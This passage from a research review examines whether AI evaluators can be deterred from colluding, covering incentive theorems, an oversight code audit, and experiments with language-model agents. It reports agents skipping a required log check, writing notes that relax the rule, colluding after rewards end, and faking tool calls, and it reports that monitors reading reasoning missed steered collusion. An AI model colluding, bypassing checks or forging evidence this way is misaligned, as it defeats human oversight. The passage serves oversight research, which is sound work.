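Under Alqithami's theorem, if the average cost of interventions exceeds an adversary's expected gain, the long-run share of compromised interactions stays below some bound less than one. This is much weaker than deterrence, because A and B could collude in 99 weeks out of 100 and the share would still be below one.

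Alqithami defines "cost" to include computing time and network traffic as well as financial penalties. The company could therefore double its spending on computers without taking anything from a corrupt evaluator. A cost deters collusion only if it falls on the colluders because they colluded.

Even a penalty that falls on colluders needs an adjustment for the chance of detection and for delay. Suppose evaluator A is offered a bribe of 10, and an intervention would take 5 a week from A for ten weeks, or 50 in total. If the probability of detection is p = 0.2, the expected penalty is 10 before discounting and about 7.6 at δ = 0.95, so A still takes the bribe. A rule that compares penalty times horizon with the largest possible gain would wrongly treat this arrangement as safe.

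The evidence for the framework comes from 87,480 simulated runs under 324 combinations of conditions. In 96% of these combinations, the framework reduced the share of compromised interactions relative to a standard method of training agents by trial and error. The median reduction was 11.9%, so if half of all interactions were compromised under the standard method, about 44% would be under the framework. Median social welfare hardly changed.

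When Alqithami introduced adversarial agents, the system took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation. With 10% of agents adversarial, its first choice of culprit was right 97% of the time on average. This is useful evidence about attribution, which most of the proofs discussed earlier assume. The delay still weakens deterrence, because an agent that gains 10 a step would have collected 710 by then, before discounting, and a penalty equal to one step's gain would be far too small. Some adversaries may avoid detection for longer, since the threat model allows them to know the thresholds and stay just below them.

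### A code audit of Hierarchical Delegated Oversight

Hierarchical Delegated Oversight breaks an oversight question into a tree of debates and sends the claims to different kinds of verifiers. *Detailed Code Audit Report* (2024), from Agents4Science, a conference for research produced with AI agents, examines the software behind this system, which its developers submitted to the conference. The code contains four measures against collusion: random assignment of verifiers, a diverse set of verifiers, consistency checks, and periodic audits.

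The verifiers in the submitted code are simulations. One scores a claim higher if it contains words such as "true" or "correct", then adds a random number to the score. In the demonstration, the system rejected all four misaligned cases but also rejected both aligned ones. It never delegated a question to a lower level of the tree. Its recorded accuracy was 76.7%, compared with the 95% claimed in the submission.

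The verifier in this code matches words and draws random numbers. It models neither bribes nor future income, so running the code cannot show whether the four measures would deter evaluators who wanted to collude. These findings concern the software and its demonstration, not whether a mathematical argument for the design would be valid.

### The assumptions compared

| Design | Gain from dishonesty | Who decides that a report was wrong | Future loss | Kind of result |
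| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *TRUST* | No bribe or other outside gain | The consensus of the auditors | Reputation changes the chance of a later penalty, but the theorem does not calculate the loss | Profit or loss for two fixed kinds of auditor |
| SIGIL, by Shen and colleagues | A bribe smaller than the penalty | A majority weighted by reputation and assumed to be honest, with a possible re-audit | Absent from the proof and from auditors' pay in the simulation | One-round dominance and equilibrium if the others are honest; a simulation of four fixed patterns |
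| AME, by Shi and colleagues | The cost saved by doing less work | A random audit assumed to be reliable | Included in the bound, but its size depends on an unspecified link between reputation and earnings | Honesty beats a single act of cheating by one provider |
| Accountability framework, by Alqithami | The adversary's expected gain | Rules set by the designers and applied by statistical tests | Not a separate term in the theorem's condition | A limit below one on the long-run share of compromised interactions; simulations |
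| Hierarchical Delegated Oversight, audited by Agents4Science | Not assessed in the code audit | Simulated verifiers in the demonstration | Not assessed in the code audit | Working code with four anti-collusion measures, without a test on real verifiers |

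## Experiments with language models that check each other

The proofs assume that evaluators compare a present gain with a discounted future loss and choose whichever option is worth more. A language model that seems to make this comparison may instead be following its instructions, repeating what earned points before, or imitating strategies from its training text. Several studies from 2026 help distinguish these explanations, although only two varied how long the agents could expect to keep playing.

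### A game with an impossible rule

The experiments most similar to the case of the company's two inspectors use a game from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, 2026). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the game's rules. Two agents play ten episodes. In each episode, each agent uses software tools to solve its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and a log records every tool call. The agents then exchange five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters each, before each accepts or rejects the other's work.

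The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log. Logs usually run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and only about 1,000 can get through, so the rule requires a rejection every time. But both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work. They then see their reward and which verdicts were right, and each writes a private note. They remember all of this in later episodes. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

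The model that Luo and colleagues trained solves about 87% of its tasks. Accepting a peer's work without the log therefore earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earns 1.3. This difference of 7.4 points doesn't depend on the other agent's verdict, so acceptance strictly dominates rejection in points within a single episode. The game has no penalty, and no future points are at stake. An agent that cared only about points and expected its peer to be right more than half the time would therefore accept from the first episode, whatever its discount factor.

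The agents behave differently. Their instructions are to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, and in the first episode the untrained model never accepts without the log. It starts accepting without the log after receiving feedback from the game, usually more than once, that its rejection was wrong. The model is learning from past rewards, which requires no calculation about the future.

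When both agents skip a required check, they collude only in a loose sense. Both benefit, but the work they approve is usually good, and most pairs never make an agreement. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) classified how collusion began in 45 pairs and found an explicit agreement in only nine.

### How often models collude

According to Luo and colleagues, the original study found at least one collusive episode in 93.6% of interactions across ten models. They also rescored that study's published records on ten task sequences, where each model had one ten-episode interaction per sequence.

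| Model | Collusive episodes | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |

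Luo and colleagues argue that more capable agents face more pressure to collude, because when a peer is usually right, every rejection looks like a mistake. The results for the two Claude models fit this argument, but skill at the tasks cannot explain the whole ranking. Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded most often but solved fewer tasks than most of the models, and Gemma colluded least often but solved more tasks than four of the others.

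In the original records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a private note that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. Among agents that were still rejecting, 63.8% accepted in the episode after such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. A note might only record a change that was already under way, but the order of events suggests that writing the notes leads the agents to abandon the rule.

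### Taking the reward away

Cahyono asked whether collusion continues after its cause disappears. He used only code tasks and two rounds of messages, with three models: OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When a pair had accepted each other's work for the second time, he saved its history. He then resumed that history several times, changing one thing each time, so that he could compare each pair with itself. The study has 15 histories per model and 1,325 runs in total. The table gives the share of the next four or five episodes that were collusive.

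| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and a notice says so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are blank | 0% | 0% | 0% |

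The reward was necessary to start collusion, since pairs that never received it did not collude in any of their ten episodes. But ending the reward made little difference to two of the models. GPT-6-Luna colluded less after the notice in only 8 of its 15 histories, so the drop could be chance.

This persistence does not by itself contradict the theory. Once the reward stops, accepting and rejecting both earn nothing, so payoffs alone do not predict what an agent will do, as with the ties discussed earlier. The rule should have broken the tie in favour of rejection, and it did for agents with no memory of the rewarded episodes.

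The penalty is a better test. Suppose a peer's work is correct with probability q. With a penalty of 10 for accepting without the log, accepting earns 10q − 10 and rejecting earns 10(1 − q), so rejecting is better by 20(1 − q), or 2.6 points if q is 0.87. A payoff-maximising agent that understood the penalty would stop accepting, but all three models mostly kept accepting.

However, the test was short and the incentive was weak. The agents had only four episodes to notice a 2.6-point difference in a reward that changed by 10 points whenever a verdict turned out wrong, and nobody told them why their reward had fallen. The difference was zero if a peer was always right.

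When the audit message named the violation and the penalty stayed the same, GPT-6-Luna colluded less in all 15 histories, while the other two models changed only a little. The message may have helped the agent work out the penalty for accepting, or may only have reminded it of the rule. No group received the message without the penalty, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

By contrast, larger deposits reduced collusion in the tests in *Breaking the Secret*. Cahyono points out that such measures act on collusion while it is forming, whereas his act on pairs that already collude. There is good evidence that changing incentives affects whether models start colluding, but much weaker evidence that it makes them stop. Together, the results suggest that an overseer has more influence over language models by setting incentives before they start work than by correcting them afterwards.

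### New partners and old memories

If colluders keep their agreement for fear of losing future favours, replacing one of them should end it. Cahyono tested this by wiping one agent's memory, effectively replacing it with a newcomer. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted, so no pair colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna about the replacement left its rate at 73%, so its conduct had not depended on any promise or threat from the old partner.

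Collusion returned when one agent was replaced but the reward stayed in place. Within five episodes, the pair had twice accepted each other's work in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, this happened in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, with or without an experienced agent. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. If an overseer replaces one corrupt evaluator but leaves the reward in place, the evaluator it kept may therefore speed up the corruption of the new one.

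Collusion persisted through the agents' memory. Deleting only the old messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, cut it to 45% for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono let the agents remember only their most recent episodes, and they stopped colluding once none of the remembered episodes had been rewarded.

Cahyono tried to rule out habit as the explanation for this persistence. He cut the histories off before the first mutual acceptance, when they were mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow acceptance based on a summary. At least 29 of each model's first 30 verdicts were acceptances, so the agents were not just repeating their past actions. He concludes that colluders have learned that a summary is enough evidence. But these agents had a new instruction that permitted acceptance, while the agents whose reward stopped had no new reason to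 change their behavior. Habit could still explain part of the persistence when the instructions stay the same.

The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. In trials with a notice that complete logs could now be sent, the experimenter made one agent's work faulty. Its partner accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. The rule and accuracy both favoured rejection in these trials, whereas they conflicted in the original game. This remedy would not help against a supplier's bribe, because better communication doesn't remove the bribe.

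These rates may overstate how persistent collusion generally is, because Cahyono used only pairs that started to collude within ten rewarded episodes. Pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

### Training on verified evidence

Luo and colleagues left the game's reward alone and trained the agents. They first considered penalising the acceptance of bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting bad work costs a further λ. Without the log, accepting is then worse than rejecting only if

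λ > (4q−2)/(1−q).

The numerator is the average gain from accepting and the denominator is the chance that the penalty applies, so the formula is the same as the earlier rule for the size of a fine. The penalty must exceed about 11 if peers are right 87% of the time, 36 if they are right 95% of the time, and 196 if they are right 99% of the time.

Their method, PROVE, instead rewards verdicts according to the evidence behind them.

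| Evidence | Accept | Reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete log received, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejection strictly dominates acceptance, however good the peer is. A program checks the messages against the original log and catches every acceptance that breaks the rule. In this report's terms, the penalty is immediate and the detection probability is 1, so deterrence does not depend on future rent.

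The training used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and 192 interactions of six episodes each. The agents still saw the game's ordinary reward and feedback. The method also assigns a separate reward to each message, note and verdict, and to the agent's work on its own task. After four rounds of training, a version without the reward for task work solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method, and colluded more.

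On ten task sequences not used in training, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. Acceptances without the log fell from 72.5% of verdicts to 5.5%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts and the untrained agent still did so in 69.0%. Because collusion needs both signatures, training one evaluator in each pair would prevent most of it in this game.

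The trained agents did not become better at maximising points. A pair that always rejects earns each agent about 2.6 points an episode, compared with 17.4 for a pair that always accepts. The trained agents received a message that a rejection was wrong 86% of the time, almost as often as the untrained agents (91%). They wrote a note relaxing the rule after 32% of these messages, down from 78%, and acted on the note in the next episode only 9% of the time, down from 72%. Changing the training incentives therefore produced agents that largely ignore the incentives in the game. This is encouraging for an overseer that trains its own evaluators, but it is not evidence that reputation deters them.

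The method works only where something the agents don't control can check the evidence. It suits a rule such as "approve the code only after the tests pass", but Luo and colleagues exclude rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess, which would rule out much of what the company's inspectors do. Agents may also forge the evidence. Luo and colleagues mention that agents in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, faked tool calls in their own transcripts, and they suggest signed records as a defence.

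Even when complete logs could get through, the trained agents accepted without an exact copy of the log in 33% of their verdicts. That figure falls to 21% if the check compares only letters and digits. The training covered a single game and a single rule, though its effect persisted when the rule was reworded and the message limits changed. Nobody has tested the trained agents with a bribe from outside the game.

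### Warnings and fines in a pricing game

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests how warnings about monitoring affect two copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that set prices for competing firms. Over 20 runs of 300 periods each, agents told to maximise profit averaged 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. A warning that someone would monitor their behaviour lowered the average to 0.28, though the margins of error are wide enough that this drop could be due to chance. A warning that someone would monitor their thoughts left the average at 0.44.

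A payoff-maximising agent has no reason to respond to such a warning unless detection reduces its payoff, and in these runs it did not. The study also added fines set by another copy of the model, but the average fell only to 0.39. The fines were generally a few per cent of profits. Without them, the agents had earned about 23% more than the competitive profit, so the fines were too small to make competition more attractive.

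The model also responded oddly to direct instructions. When its prompt told it to avoid collusion, the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly price of 1.925. Profits fell, so both the firms and their customers were worse off. The larger GPT-5.4 responded to such instructions more sensibly, so some of these results reflect the limits of a small model.

By adjusting a model's internal activity, researchers moved its pricing from almost fully competitive (0.01) to highly collusive (0.78). A language model that read its reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and none of the seven judges they tried tracked the change. If evaluators behave like this model, reading their reasoning could be close to useless for detecting collusion.

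### Repetition, reputation and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare ways of getting language models to cooperate when each would gain by acting selfishly. They test six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and repeat every combination of players three times, for more than 50,000 decisions. They prompt each model to maximise its own points.

In the repeated version, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds. In the reputation versions, players change partners every round but can see what their new partner did before. A mediator is a third party that follows a published plan to play for those who delegate to it. A contract lets players agree on payments that depend on their actions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

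| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection of the most successful models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with the history of earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually replace lower-earning ones, but no model changes its own behaviour.

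The difference between single-round and repeated play is the best evidence here that language models respond to the prospect of future rounds. Nearly all the models defected when they met only once, as a payoff-maximising player would, and their explanations often refer to their own gain. In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium under every arrangement except the single round, so the differences between the other rows come from how the models play.

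Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between players can take the form of collusion. When the players are reviewers trading favours, an overseer wants to prevent that cooperation. The results then support changing evaluators' partners, because changing partners cut the players' average payoff from 0.59 to 0.32 or less, even though new partners could see each other's records. They also suggest that enforceable side contracts between AI evaluators would be more dangerous than informal promises.

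The low figures for reputation are less informative about the company's trusted score. The models in these games had to enforce reputation themselves, by treating good and bad partners differently, and received no extra payment for a clean record. They enforced it poorly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

### Does the length of the future matter?

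The theory's most specific prediction is that behaviour should change when the discount factor crosses a threshold.

| Experiment | Future the agents faced | Was the discount factor varied? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cahyono | Fixed sequences of up to 13 episodes in the main runs | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Six or ten episodes | No |
| Pricing game | 300 periods | No |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Continuation probability of 0.8 | Yes, from 0.7 to 0.9, in the prisoner's dilemma |
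| Pal and colleagues | "Several rounds" in the first experiment | Yes, from 0.5 to 0.99 |

The last row refers to *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* by Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026). They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. They then told the models the probability that the game would end after each round, using values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

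Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not change their strategies as the game became more likely to end. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 became less forgiving. These changes are in the direction the theory predicts. GPT-4o's strategy changed without a clear pattern.

But at these values, not responding to the continuation probability is consistent with maximising payoffs. Under grim trigger, a player who defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever δ is at least ½. The same threshold applies to the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, where the gain and the later losses are both 1. They found that repeated play was insensitive to the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Neither study tested a value below ½, where a payoff-maximising player would have to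 stop cooperating. Under the reputation arrangements, a lower continuation probability went with more cooperation, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

The strategies show more clearly that some models do not optimise. Claude defected only after its partner had exploited it, and after a round of mutual defection it cooperated again. A partner that always defects against this strategy earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3, the same as cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, defection earns slightly more with any discounting. When the game had a chance of ending, Gemini and GPT-5 also did not produce equilibrium strategies, although they were the two models that adapted in the expected direction.

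Pal and colleagues also announced that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round, as a payoff-maximising player would, after cooperating in the first nine. The other four models cooperated to the end in all their games. None of the five showed the unravelling that backward induction predicts, so an overseer could not count on a known end date to break up collusion between models like these.

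In experiments by Pal and colleagues, adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always, and had a larger effect than the probability that the game would continue. Tewolde and colleagues also asked for the most points in their prompt, yet GPT-4o earned 1.75 points a round in their repeated prisoner's dilemma, close to the 2 from full cooperation. Pal and colleagues demanded a one-letter answer and described only the previous round, while Tewolde and colleagues let GPT-4o reason first and showed it three rounds. Such details of the prompt may matter as much as the payoffs.

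No evaluator in these experiments earns a rent that it would lose if an overseer caught it colluding. A direct test could use the numbers from the running example, where a payoff-maximising model would take the bribe of 10 when the chance of another week is 0.85 and refuse it when the chance is 0.95. If a model did the same in both cases, longer contracts would not make it more honest.
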